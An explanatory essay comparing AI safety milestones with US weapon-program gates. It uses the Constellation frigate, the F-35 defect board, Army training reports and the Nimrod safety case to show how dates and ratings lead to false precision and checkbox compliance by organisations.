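# When AI safety milestones become deadlines: false precision and checkbox compliance

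## What is a safety milestone, and when does it become a deadline?

An AI safety milestone is a named point in a plan by which specific safety work should be finished, such as testing a new model or protecting its code from theft. AI companies write milestones into their public safety policies, and governments write them into law. The practice comes from engineering, and the US Department of Defense has one of the most formal versions, a fixed series of milestones for buying new weapons.

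Many milestones have a date. The date helps to organize the work, but customers, investors, ministers and the teams waiting on the work soon plan around it. Once keeping the date matters more than finishing the work, the milestone has become a deadline, and the people in charge can meet it without improving safety, by rewording the milestone, splitting it in two, waiving it, or just declaring it met.

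### The parts of a gate

Suppose an electrician rewiring a house plans to finish the wiring by June 1. That is a milestone. A building inspector has to approve the wiring before the plasterers close up the walls, so the inspection is a *gate*, a milestone that the project must pass before something else may begin. The inspector works from a list of conditions written in advance (every circuit tested, no bare joints). Those are the *exit criteria*. The inspector is the *decision authority*, the person or body entitled to say that the project has passed. If the inspector signs a form letting the plasterers start even though one circuit is unfinished, that is a *waiver*, a formal decision to go through a gate without meeting its exit criteria. A waiver is legitimate and, unlike quietly lowering the standard, leaves a record of who accepted which gap.

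Now suppose the plasterers can come on Monday or not until August, and that once the plaster is on, finding a fault means breaking the wall. The gate is *evidence-driven* if the walls stay open until the inspector has seen sound wiring, and *date-driven* if they will be closed on Monday regardless. It is still date-driven even if the inspector signs on Sunday night, because the signature no longer depends on the wiring.

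Mark Husband, a Pentagon adviser on why weapon programs go wrong, drew much the same distinction between "event-driven" and "schedule-driven" programs in *Schedule or Event Driven?* (2014). In an event-driven program, managers map out all the work, estimate a reasonable time for each activity, account for dependencies, and calculate the end date from that. In a schedule-driven program, they fix both the end date and the content, then cut the activities to fit. By this definition, a program can run late or have little slack without being schedule-driven. Every real program has some fixed dates, and a few cannot move, such as the launch date of a probe that has to meet a planet. A team facing such a date can still plan honestly by delivering less on the day. If the content is fixed too, the team has to cut time from the work, and curtailed testing is first on Husband's list of the usual ways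 to do that.

One of Husband's cases is the Rifleman Radio, a handheld set for US Army soldiers. The radio proved unreliable in development testing, and the program fell behind, completing only 33 percent of the tests meant to show it was ready for a full operational trial. The Pentagon's head of developmental testing recommended fixing the radio and finishing the tests first. But the trial was part of a large field exercise, with a test range and military units that would be hard to get again, so the Army went ahead. The radio proved unreliable in the trial too.

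### Milestones A, B and C

A US weapon program typically goes through three major milestones, each of which normally brings a marked increase in resources, according to *Acquisition Reform* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Milestone A lets the program start *technology maturation and risk reduction*, when contractors, often several in competition, build prototypes and try to resolve doubts about new technology. Milestone B lets it start *engineering and manufacturing development*, the design, building and testing of the complete system. Milestone C lets it start *production and deployment*, usually with small batches at first.

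Milestone B matters most of the three. In *Milestone B*, the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, calls it the critical decision point because it commits the organization to a particular product, budget, set of suppliers and schedule. After that, many people hold contracts and stopping is expensive.

On paper, these gates depend on evidence. Under the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the decision authority approves the exit criteria for the maturation phase at Milestone A, before that phase starts. At Milestone B, the program must demonstrate that it has adequately reduced every source of risk, and the decision authority then records the technical events required before production. The Milestone C review normally covers test results, the stability of the design and any serious manufacturing risks. A program normally holds a preliminary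 design review before Milestone B, but the decision authority may waive it, in which case the program schedules the review as early as possible in the next phase. Officials may waive statutory requirements only where the statute allows it.

Congress has written some of the conditions for Milestone B into law. Until December 2024, the decision authority had to certify that a program met them, but could waive the certification to meet critical national security objectives. Congress then removed both the certification and the waiver. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4252 Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, requires the decision authority to confirm in writing that the decision took account of fourteen factors, one of which is that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". Without the waiver, the decision authority must consider every factor, but it can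 still approve a program that falls short on one. The law separately requires it to ensure that there is enough information to justify going ahead, and lets it rescind an approval that is no longer valid.

One official, the milestone decision authority, makes the final decision at each of the three milestones, and boards and staff only advise. The role has been shifting to lower-ranking officials. At the end of 2014, according to GAO, the Pentagon's acquisition chief held it for 38 of the 78 major programs and had delegated it to the military services for the other 40, most of which were already in production. For newer programs, the U.S. Code's *Milestone decision authority*, as it stood in 2025, assigns the role by default to the top acquisition official of the service that runs the program. The Secretary of Defense can name someone else, for instance after a large cost overrun.

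In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would each be accountable for a group of related programs, with program managers answering directly to them (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The Air Force gave its portfolio executives milestone authority from July 4, 2026, with exceptions including programs under the Pentagon's own acquisition chief (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026).

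The phrase "relevant environment" is a term from *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 for how far a technology has been shown to work. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle; at level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment; and at level 9, the finished system has been shown to work in actual use. According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), assessors use these ratings to judge whether a technology is developed enough to build into a larger system without too much risk. TRLs are the best-known *maturity rating*, which is any ordered scale that sums up how ready a technology, a safeguard or an organization is.

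A single-digit rating leaves a lot out, and it becomes part of a gate only when someone makes a minimum level an exit criterion. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, meant to take no more than five years, and its policy does not clearly require mature technology at the start. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs entered that route with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025.

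### The three forms of AI safety milestone

The simplest safety milestone is a dated goal, where a developer announces that it will finish some piece of safety work by a certain time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a list of goals for the coming months and years called its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to launch ambitious research projects on security. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic describes the goals as "no hard commitments". A dated goal is therefore a milestone but usually not a gate. Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model if it misses one, and says only that falling short would reflect poorly on the company.

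A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards under a developer's *frontier safety framework*. These frameworks are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. One threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 version is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

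That threshold has no date. In principle it depends on evidence of what a model can do, and the safeguards must be in place when the ability arrives. But the company that judges whether a model has crossed the line generally wants to release it. While a weapon program's manager gains by declaring the system ready, an AI developer gains by declaring that its model is not yet dangerous enough to count. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it.

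The third form is the legal application date, the day a law's duties begin to bind. For example, the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. Legislators set these dates well in advance, so the milestone is date-driven and arrives whether or not anyone has worked out how to test for compliance. This is not necessarily a fault, since a duty with no starting date would bind nobody.

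### False precision and checkbox compliance

Milestones of every kind can mislead, and they do it in two ways that are worth keeping apart.

*False precision* means stating a date or a rating more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. In its 2026 audit, GAO found that some major weapon programs had postponed critical interim steps without changing their final delivery dates, and it questioned how realistic those dates were. Such dates still look exact but no longer indicate when the weapons will arrive.

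Sometimes the people who choose the number know this. A program manager told Husband that when a troubled surveillance satellite program was restructured, the Secretary of the Air Force picked, from three plans, one with a 3 percent chance of staying within its cost. A budget figure alone doesn't show whether that chance is 3 percent or 80 percent. An industry executive had also promised that the launch date was achievable, but the program broke its schedule again.

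*Checkbox compliance* is satisfying the wording or paperwork of a requirement without achieving its purpose. For example, an AI company might require a safety test before each release so that somebody can use the result to decide whether to release the model. If staff run the test the night before the launch and file the result, but nobody with the power to delay the launch reads it, the company has met the requirement without using the result in its decision.

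False precision misstates what people know, as when an honest team does all its work properly but announces a finishing date it had no grounds for. Checkbox compliance misstates what people did, and it can happen even when the date is reasonable, if a team fills in the forms and skips the work. Either problem can occur alone. A wider estimate corrects false precision, but correcting checkbox compliance requires checking the work itself. Still, false precision easily leads to checkbox compliance, because when an unrealistic date arrives and the work is half done, the easiest response is to record it as finished.

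### Why compare AI with weapons?

Weapon programs are a useful comparison mainly because outsiders have documented what happened to them. The Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest programs, and it makes many of the commitments before anyone knows whether the technology will work. AI developers are in a similar position when they invest in a model whose abilities they cannot fully predict. But GAO audits the Pentagon's programs and publishes its findings. Its 2026 assessment, the 24th in an annual series, covered 104 programs, many of them by name, with their delays and cost increases. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safety plans, most of which are less than three years old.

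The comparison is weak in several places. The Pentagon buys its weapons and can refuse to pay for production until a contractor shows results. AI has no single buyer with that power. A developer can release a model to millions of customers who have no say over the developer's gates.

AI development also moves much faster than weapons development. Major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Anthropic went from the first version of its framework to a substantially different third version in under two and a half years, so the exit criteria can change between models.

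Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact", according to Williams and Freund, although an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The Pentagon's decision authorities also usually belong to the military service that wants the weapon, but other officials provide independent scrutiny. Cost analysts make their own estimates, and for major programs a testing director must report on whether the weapon works before production can expand beyond the first small batches. AI developers have few such independent reviewers, mostly by their own choice.

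A weapons gate is mostly a check on whether a system performs, and the buyer and the troops bear much of the harm if the result is wrong. AI safety gates are meant to establish whether a system that already performs well could do serious harm, often to people who never used it. The history of weapons programs is therefore more useful for predicting how officials and managers behave as a date approaches than for deciding what an AI developer should test.

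## How were weapon programs declared ready when they were not?

Outsiders can trace, step by step, how officials moved two American weapon programs past a milestone with the work unfinished. The Navy's way of counting documents made the design of its Constellation class frigate look nearly done. On the F-35 fighter, a review board lowered the severity ratings of 19 known defects a few months before the program was due to finish development. The frigate evidence is stronger because federal auditors used the Navy's data and interviewed its officials, while the account of the F-35 meeting comes from a watchdog group that obtained the minutes.

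### The frigate that was 88 percent designed

The Navy began the frigate program in 2017, after years of rising costs and poor performance with an earlier small warship, the Littoral Combat Ship. It planned to buy up to 20 frigates for more than $22 billion. To save time and avoid technical surprises, it chose to adapt an Italian frigate that was already at sea. In April 2020 it hired the Wisconsin shipbuilder Fincantieri Marinette Marine to finish the design and build the first ships, with the first delivery due in April 2026.

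The relevant milestone here is the start of construction. According to GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024), leading commercial shipbuilders finish the "functional design" before they start to build. To do this, they settle the steel structure, decide where the pipes, cables and ducts will run, and put all of it into a 3D model. They use the model to prepare work instructions for each block of the hull. A builder who starts before the design is complete risks having to tear out finished work or do jobs in the wrong order if the design changes.

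The Navy's changes to the Italian ship filled 511 design documents. The shipbuilder submitted each one and revised it in response to Navy engineers' comments until the Navy approved it, often after several rounds. In July 2022, a month before construction began, the shipbuilder was still answering more than 170 critical comments on one document about the ship's structure.

The Navy scored a document as 50 to 75 percent complete as soon as the shipbuilder handed it in, before it was approved and whatever it contained. Navy engineering officials told GAO that some documents arrived largely incomplete and some had no design content. The Navy still credited these documents as 50 percent complete. The officials thought the shipbuilder was trying to meet the contract's submission deadlines.

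By law, the Secretary of the Navy must certify to Congress that the functional design is complete. The Secretary did so in August 2022 and approved construction. The figure the Navy certified was 88 percent, according to later GAO testimony reported in *Pentagon Fails to Learn from Shipbuilding Misadventures*, an article by the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste. The certification was checkbox compliance. Navy policy lets the decision authority choose how to measure design progress, and GAO accepted that the certification met the statute, but it could not find a clear connection between the design data and the decision that the ship was ready to build.

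By February 2024, a year and a half into construction, the Navy had approved 168 of the 511 documents, or 33 percent. A rough calculation, which is not the Navy's own formula, illustrates how much partial credit could add. Suppose every document has equal weight and the shipbuilder had submitted all of the other 343. An approved document scores 1, and a submitted one scores either 0.5 or 0.75.

- At 50 percent credit: (168 + 343 × 0.5) ÷ 511 = 66 percent
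- At 75 percent credit: (168 + 343 × 0.75) ÷ 511 = 83 percent

So a design with a third of its documents approved could be rated anywhere from two thirds to five sixths complete. Under the same assumptions, a shipbuilder could reach 50 percent by submitting 511 blank files. Answering the engineers' comments, the slow part of the job, would add only the last quarter or half of the score.

The Navy's real formula must have been more generous than this, or weighted differently, because the program reported 92 percent in August 2023. Program officials said structural design alone made up 20 percent of the total, so unequal weights may explain some of the gap.

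Program officials told GAO that partial credit gave them a better view of progress than a simple split between approved and not approved. If only approved documents count, a drawing with one open comment scores the same as an empty file, and 33 percent surely understated the work done by February 2024. However, the Navy gave partial credit before anyone had judged the content. Its engineers, who wrote the comments, knew which documents were poor, but their knowledge did not affect the score.

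The unapproved documents soon delayed the ship. Without approved documents the shipbuilder could not finish the 3D model, and without the model it could not finish the work instructions. It kept a list of 47 priority documents, some affecting several parts of the ship, and in July 2022 it expected to close them all by January 2023. By October 2023 the list had grown to 70, and the Navy and the shipbuilder had closed 15. Officials said the list grew because they were concentrating on the most critical documents, not because there was more to design. As of September 2023 the shipbuilder had built 3.6 percent of the first frigate, compared with the 35.5 percent scheduled.

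By November 2022, three months after construction started, the Navy had concluded that the shipbuilder would probably miss the April 2026 delivery date. The forecast later moved to December 2027 and then to 2029.

### What happened when the Navy changed the score

GAO's auditors recommended that the Navy measure the quality of the documents instead of the quantity, and the Navy agreed. An update to GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) reports that by August 2024 the program was giving credit only for approved documents. This change lowered reported design progress, which had been 92 percent in August 2023. In December 2024, after sixteen more months of design work, it was 70 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026). GAO found that by September 2025, after three years of construction, it had risen to 87 percent,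 roughly the figure the Navy had certified when construction began.

Even with a better measure, the Navy seems to have kept to the calendar. In December 2024 it reportedly expected to have a mature design by May 2025, and Navy officials say that the program did validate the design's maturity that May. Four months later the program reported that the design was 87 percent complete. Both statements can be true, since a design may be good enough to work from before every document is signed. But the Navy had also promised to require a complete functional design before starting the second frigate, and in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service described construction of that ship as under way. Unless the program finished the last 13 percent very quickly, the Navy did not hold the second ship to that requirement either.

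By then the program had mostly ended. In November 2025 the Navy cut the planned class from 20 ships to two and canceled work on four of the six ships under contract. The first ship was about 12 percent complete. In March 2026 the Navy stopped ordering material for the remaining two while it reviewed whether to keep them.

The scoring method explains only part of this. Navy Secretary John Phelan gave a different reason, saying the frigate had 80 percent of the cost of a destroyer and 60 percent of the capability. "You might as well build destroyers," he said. The Navy had also badly underestimated the work of adapting the Italian ship. According to one press report, less than 15 percent of the original design survived, down from about 85 percent at one point. By July 2025 the ship was more than 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated. When the Navy announced delays to several shipbuilding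 programs in 2024, it also cited shortages of workers and supplies.

GAO called the cut a predictable outcome of the program's strategy, under which the Navy had committed more than $3.4 billion to building six ships before completing the design. An accurate score in August 2022 would have given officials a reason to delay approving construction while a delay was still fairly cheap, though it would not have made the design any easier.

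The Navy had also had similar problems before the frigate. In March 2025 testimony, GAO compared the Navy's practices on the program with its earlier performance on the Littoral Combat Ship, whose failings had led the Navy to start over with the frigate.

### The F-35 board meeting of June 2018

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 in three versions, for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Under the program's 2003 plan, development was to end before 2010. By the summer of 2018 it was still unfinished, after several cost overruns, and officials said they would finish it that year. Service leaders wanted to start operational testing, in which independent evaluators try out a weapon under realistic combat conditions, by September 15.

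Testers sort the F-35's defects into two categories. Category I covers defects that may cause death, severe injury or major damage to the aircraft, that critically restrict its combat readiness, or that would stop the production line. Category II covers less serious defects that could impede a mission. In January 2018 the program had 111 open Category I defects and 855 open Category II defects.

Under Pentagon rules, a program must resolve all critical defects before production can expand beyond the initial low rate, unless the decision authority approves an exception. A board can therefore remove an obstacle to production by moving a critical defect to Category II, even if nobody has fixed the aircraft.

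The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that investigates government waste, obtained the minutes of the F-35 Deficiency Review Board's meeting on June 4, 2018. According to POGO's *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to “Complete” Development*, the board moved 19 defects from Category I to Category II at that meeting, and ten had no plan for a correction. The board made a few of the changes because the test engineers recommended them. It made three of the changes "per direction from" the program's director of engineering, who did not attend and whose deputy chaired the meeting. For most of the other changes, POGO found no justification in the minutes.

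One defect affected the transponder that identifies the aircraft to controllers on the ground. It is meant to switch automatically to an emergency signal when the pilot ejects, but testers found that it did not. The pilot would have to switch it by hand before ejecting, and might not have time. Hours could then pass before anyone knew that the aircraft had crashed. The testers had given this defect the highest possible rating. The board lowered the rating and recorded no plan to fix the defect.

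Another defect kept F-35 pilots from seeing the target coordinates stored in a guided bomb. They could see only the coordinates they had sent to it. When troops call for an air strike close to their position, the pilot has to read the coordinates back to a controller so that the bomb doesn't hit friendly soldiers or civilians. The board downgraded this defect too, although the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose office is independent of the program, had called it a serious concern in his latest annual report.

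The people who would run the operational tests or fly the aircraft in combat had little say. The minutes list eleven attendees from the F-35 program's own board and eleven from the flight test teams at two bases. POGO's sources said the flight testers effectively worked for the program office too. Only three people came from the operational test team, and the most senior was a major. The only attendee from the combat units was an Air Force lieutenant colonel. Nobody attended from the Navy's or Marine Corps' units.

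This account comes from POGO, which is openly hostile to the F-35. Its article does not give the program's reasons because neither the Department of Defense nor Lockheed Martin answered its request for comment. Minutes are often terse, so the board may have had reasons that were not recorded. Testers also sometimes rate a fault too severely at first, and correcting that is part of a review board's job. The minutes cover only one meeting, so they do not show how the board treated the rest of the Category I list.

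Still, some details are hard to explain as routine administration. An official who was not present directed three of the changes, and more than half of the 19 defects left the serious category with no plan for a repair. The independent testing director was on record as considering the bomb-coordinate defect more serious. This could have happened without anyone lying, because the board that decided which defects were serious enough to delay the end of development was made up largely of people who wanted it to end.

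### Six ways to declare a gate met

These two programs and some others in GAO's 2026 audit illustrate six methods for getting through a gate on time. Each method can be used honestly, because plans have to change as people learn more, and honest and dishonest uses can look much the same on paper.

1. *Credit for submission.* Managers count work as done, or mostly done, when it arrives. On the frigate, officials could describe the structural design as highly mature in July 2023, when most of its 26 supporting documents were still incomplete. An honest manager can give partial credit too, but only after a reviewer has read the work and judged how much of it is usable. GAO found that commercial shipbuilders generally don't rely on a calculated percentage to decide whether they can start building. They look at which parts of the design have approval, how complete the suppliers' information is,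 and whether the materials are available.

2. *Reclassifying defects.* Officials leave the fault alone and change its rating. For a re-rating to be honest, somebody must have learned something new about the fault, and the record should say what it was. The nearest thing to this at the F-35 meeting was the case of the emergency tailhook on the Air Force version, which was swinging up and damaging the aircraft. The test sites agreed to the lower rating, and the board asked for a study of repair and replacement costs to help define "major damage". But it lowered the rating first and asked for the data afterwards. If the study had come first, the same decision would have been unremarkable.

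3. *Narrowing the scope.* Officials can reduce what the product has to do, or reduce what the gate has to check. The Navy considered the former when it told GAO in April 2024 that it might lower the frigate's speed requirement to cope with the extra weight. Later it looked at removing redundant systems and cutting the capacity of the firefighting system. It had done the latter from the beginning, by leaving the 3D model out of its score for the functional design. On the F-35, a 2017 cost-cutting study proposed dropping 3,800 test points, which the program office expected to save about ten months of flight testing.

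A change of wording can have the same effect. The auditors recommended that the shipbuilder complete the detailed design of each section of the frigate before starting to build it. The Navy agreed and revised its review criteria to include an assessment of how complete the design was, but according to GAO, the criteria still did not require the design to be complete.

Narrowing a product's scope is honest when its future users accept the loss and everyone afterwards acknowledges the reduced scope when describing the product. Dropping a test is reasonable if earlier tests have already provided the needed evidence, but not if the only reason is to save ten months.

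4. *Splitting a milestone.* The easier part of the work keeps the milestone's name and gets an early date, and the harder part goes into a later phase. The Navy did this in August 2025 with an improved version of its MK 54 torpedo. The program had been heading for first operational use in March 2033, more than five years late, partly because the new propulsion technology was maturing slowly. The Navy divided the torpedo into two increments. The first has a deadlier warhead section and the existing propulsion system, and should reach a limited operational capability by early 2031. The new propulsion will follow in a second increment, whose requirements the Navy has yet to settle. The date has improved by two years, but it is now the date of a different torpedo.

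The program office says the split lets it deliver something useful sooner, which can be a good reason. The Navy also split its new landing ship into two blocks, in December 2024, after consulting shipyards, the Marine Corps and the fleet about which requirements it could relax. This allowed it to use an existing ship design for the first block, and GAO counted the consultation in the program's favor. But an honest split needs a second part with its own requirements, budget and date. Neither program had one at the time of the 2026 audit, and officials on the landing ship had not started planning the details of the move to the second block.

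5. *Moving unfinished work past the gate.* The gate opens on schedule and the remaining work continues on the other side under another name. F-35 officials planned to deal with the leftover defects in a "follow-on modernization" phase, in which they would also be adding new capabilities to the aircraft. That phase had an estimated cost of $10.8 billion through 2024, easily enough to qualify as a major program with its own budget limits and milestones, but POGO reported that Pentagon officials resisted treating it as one. Thomas Christie, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, told the group that with defects still unresolved, development was "manifestly not nearly complete".

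Deferred work also tends to cost more. The services already had nearly 300 F-35s by then, and any later fixes would have to be retrofitted to each one. GAO estimated that retrofitting the early aircraft would cost $1.4 billion or more. The Navy planned to test the frigate's new propulsion and control systems together on land only after delivering the first ship. When the three-year delay left time to test earlier, GAO urged the Navy to add those tests to its official test plan. The Navy declined, saying that the land site was mainly for supporting ships in service.

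The MQ-25, a Navy drone that refuels other aircraft, is a better example. Its managers postponed the decision to begin production until after the first flight. The drone flew in April 2026, and the program got its approval in May. It still plans to acquire three production aircraft before developmental testing ends in 2028, so it too is leaving work until after the production decision and may have to pay for changes later. But the managers waited for the evidence they most needed, and they have said which tests remain and when they expect to finish them.

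6. *Waiver.* Here officials admit the gap and go ahead anyway. On the F-35, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had the power to approve an exception for critical defects that were still unfixed. The decision on full-rate production was still years away in June 2018. Every defect that the board moved to Category II was potentially one fewer for which she would have to answer when it came.

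Officials can use waivers as carelessly as any of the other methods, by signing them without reading the evidence or by signing so many that nobody expects to meet the criteria. An official who uses a waiver honestly records the reason for going ahead and leaves the defect's rating unchanged, so that the next person to read the list can see it hasn't been fixed.

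## Why do readiness reviews turn into paperwork?

Before a US weapon program passes a milestone, dozens of offices may review its plans and test results to make sure the work is finished. Officials have tended to respond to each failure by adding a document or a reviewer, and program staff now spend years producing files that few people read closely. The same thing has happened in US Army training and in British military aviation, where a safety file full of mistakes failed to prevent a fatal crash.

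### How the requirements piled up

The Pentagon's first weapons-buying policy, issued in 1971, was seven pages long and required a single key document to support milestone decisions. By 2013, a program approaching Milestone B had to meet up to 49 information requirements. GAO's 2015 study *Acquisition Reform* found that most of these had probably begun as legitimate reactions to problems. Programs had been bad at estimating costs, planning logistics, reviewing designs and judging whether technology was mature, so officials and Congress added a requirement for each weakness.

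Documentation requirements were rarely removed. Program managers had to write a plan for marking parts with unique identification numbers, although one military service's acquisition chief said the plan was pointless because contractors marked the parts anyway. Managers could ask for a waiver, but several officials said it was often easier to write the document. An upgrade program for the F-22 fighter asked for waivers from 17 requirements and got two.

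Congress had told GAO to look for steps that added little or no value. The auditors surveyed 24 managers whose programs had been through Milestone B or C since 2010. They also surveyed 40 officials and offices further up the hierarchy, including the acquisition chiefs of all three military services. Neither group was representative, and GAO warned that its results do not generalize to all major programs.

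On average, the programs took more than two years to complete the documents for one milestone. They spent about half the time writing and the other half getting the documents through review. The writing took 5,600 staff days, or about 22 years of work for one person. Andrew (2015) noted in *Opportunities to Streamline DOD's Milestone Review Process* that this total leaves out the reviewers' own time, which the study did not track. The total also varied a lot between programs. Of two that kept count, one spent 3,800 days and the other 9,867. Nine programs reported giving an average of 55 briefings each in roughly the year and a half before Milestone B.

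The respondents rated 24 of the 49 requirements as high value, 20 as moderate and only five as less than moderate. The high-value requirements included the documents about cost, technology and testing, which a decision authority plainly needs. But a manager with 49 requirements to meet has less time for the 24 that matter most, and less time to run the program.

### Why every reviewer wants another page

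A milestone document could pass through as many as eight levels of the hierarchy, usually one after another. The longest route GAO described was for an Air Force acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying a weapon. As many as 56 offices could review it, some more than once, and it took more than a year on average to complete. Reviewing a technology readiness assessment, a much narrower document, took seven months on average.

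Most reviewers are responsible for one subject, such as testing or cost. Officials told GAO that these specialists can have "tunnel vision", asking for changes in their own area without considering the delay or expense to the program. Nobody holds them accountable for the delay, but they might well be blamed for a gap they let through, so it is safer for them to ask for more pages. One Navy program's systems engineering plan grew from 100 pages to 243 during review, even though the senior official for systems engineering had issued guidance asking for limited, specific information.

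The program managers thought that review added high value to 10 percent of the documents, moderate value to 61 percent, and less to the remaining 29 percent. The executives above them, including the three service acquisition chiefs, gave similar ratings, so the managers' ratings probably don't only reflect a dislike of having their work checked. However, one of those chiefs and some senior Pentagon officials said staff reviews were helpful because they made sure a document was good enough before an executive saw it.

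The survey also could not measure deterrence. A review that changes nothing may still be useful if the authors took more care because they knew it was coming.

### What happens to an officer who reports 85 percent

People who face an impossible list of requirements could do what they have time for and report the rest as undone. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) tried to explain why US Army officers so often file false reports instead.

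Both are retired Army officers who teach at the Army War College. They started from a 2002 War College study, which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks while preparing to deploy. Yet units could rarely report that they hadn't finished.

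Wong and Gerras spoke with "scores" of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and concluded that officers routinely certify things that have not happened. One captain said that a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another said his unit had done its quarterly sexual assault prevention training by calling the platoons to the radio and telling them, "Don't touch girls."

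In one brigade, the commander's situation report was due on Friday, so the battalions had to report on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. The companies were therefore describing events that had not yet happened. Everyone up to the battalion commander knew the reports were inaccurate.

Honest reporting could hurt an officer's career. One officer explained that if every other company commander claims full attendance at a course, the one who truthfully reports 85 percent looks like a bad leader. The Army was also shrinking at the time, so officers were competing to stay in. Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they knew the compliance data was wrong, and some had sent in false reports themselves in earlier jobs. Soldiers were missing training, and the Army had no reliable record of which ones.

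Wong and Gerras attribute part of this to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counseling session that never took place, but after years of such forms the signature is just a way to get through the bureaucracy. But one officer said that reports of enemy contact and requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate because everybody knew what they were for. By contrast, a captain who had to summarize every incident in PowerPoint, without knowing where the summaries went, ended up copying and pasting from old ones.

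The study is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Wong and Gerras do not say exactly how many officers they spoke to, how they chose them or what share admitted to false reporting, so their claim that most officers routinely lie goes further than their data. The 297 days are better evidence of the pressure on officers, but that count was already 13 years old when the study came out. False reporting is older than the recent growth in requirements. In 1970, War College researchers called inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army", and a captain they quoted blamed impossible demands from above.

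### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during midair refueling and touched a hot pipe. In his independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave traced the design flaws as far back as 1969, but concluded that a safety document completed in 2005 should have caught them.

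That document was a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's repost of Haddon-Cave's executive summary, describes how the checks failed. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not say how much was missing. The project team could have learned this from BAE's reports but did not read them carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the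 reports. The project team later rated the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

The parts that looked finished were unreliable too. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the UK's military air safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, lists some of the errors. The safety case claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire broke out, but there was none. It also claimed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year as early as 1988.

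Any Nimrod crew could have corrected the safety case's claim about the pipe, and any mechanic could have corrected its claim about the leaks. But nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and according to Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave put much of this down to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. If everyone already believes the aircraft is safe, writing the safety case just means filling in the file. Budget pressure made things worse. *The Nimrod Review* describes how the ministry's logistics organization lost its focus on safety while trying to cut its output costs by 20 percent in five years.

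A false assurance can also be worse than none. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the imaginary fire suppression system could have discouraged people from thinking further about fire. It also warns in its manual against starting a safety case after the design is final. By then, fixing a serious fault may require a redesign that nobody wants to pay for, and the people writing the safety case are tempted to explain why the fault is acceptable.

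Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the inquiry had no statutory powers, sat in the ministry's premises and borrowed some of its staff, though he did not doubt its independence. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the inquiry could establish only a probable physical cause. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft is also a judgment about something that didn't happen. It is a fairly safe one, because BAE had already identified the pipe as a fire hazard and given it a number, and only the assessment was left to finish.

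A single crash cannot show how often safety cases fail like this, but Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar evidence from a former railway inspector, who said auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

People often explain this kind of failure with one of two laws from the social sciences. Goodhart's law, as the economist Charles Goodhart (2006) gives it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976): "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt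 the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's law explains why a completed document stops being a good sign of completed work. When nobody counts documents, engineers tend to finish a document when they finish the design, so the number of documents is a decent guide to progress. Once a manager demands documents by a certain date, people can supply them without finishing the design, as happened with the Navy's frigate. Army training certificates became unreliable in the same way.

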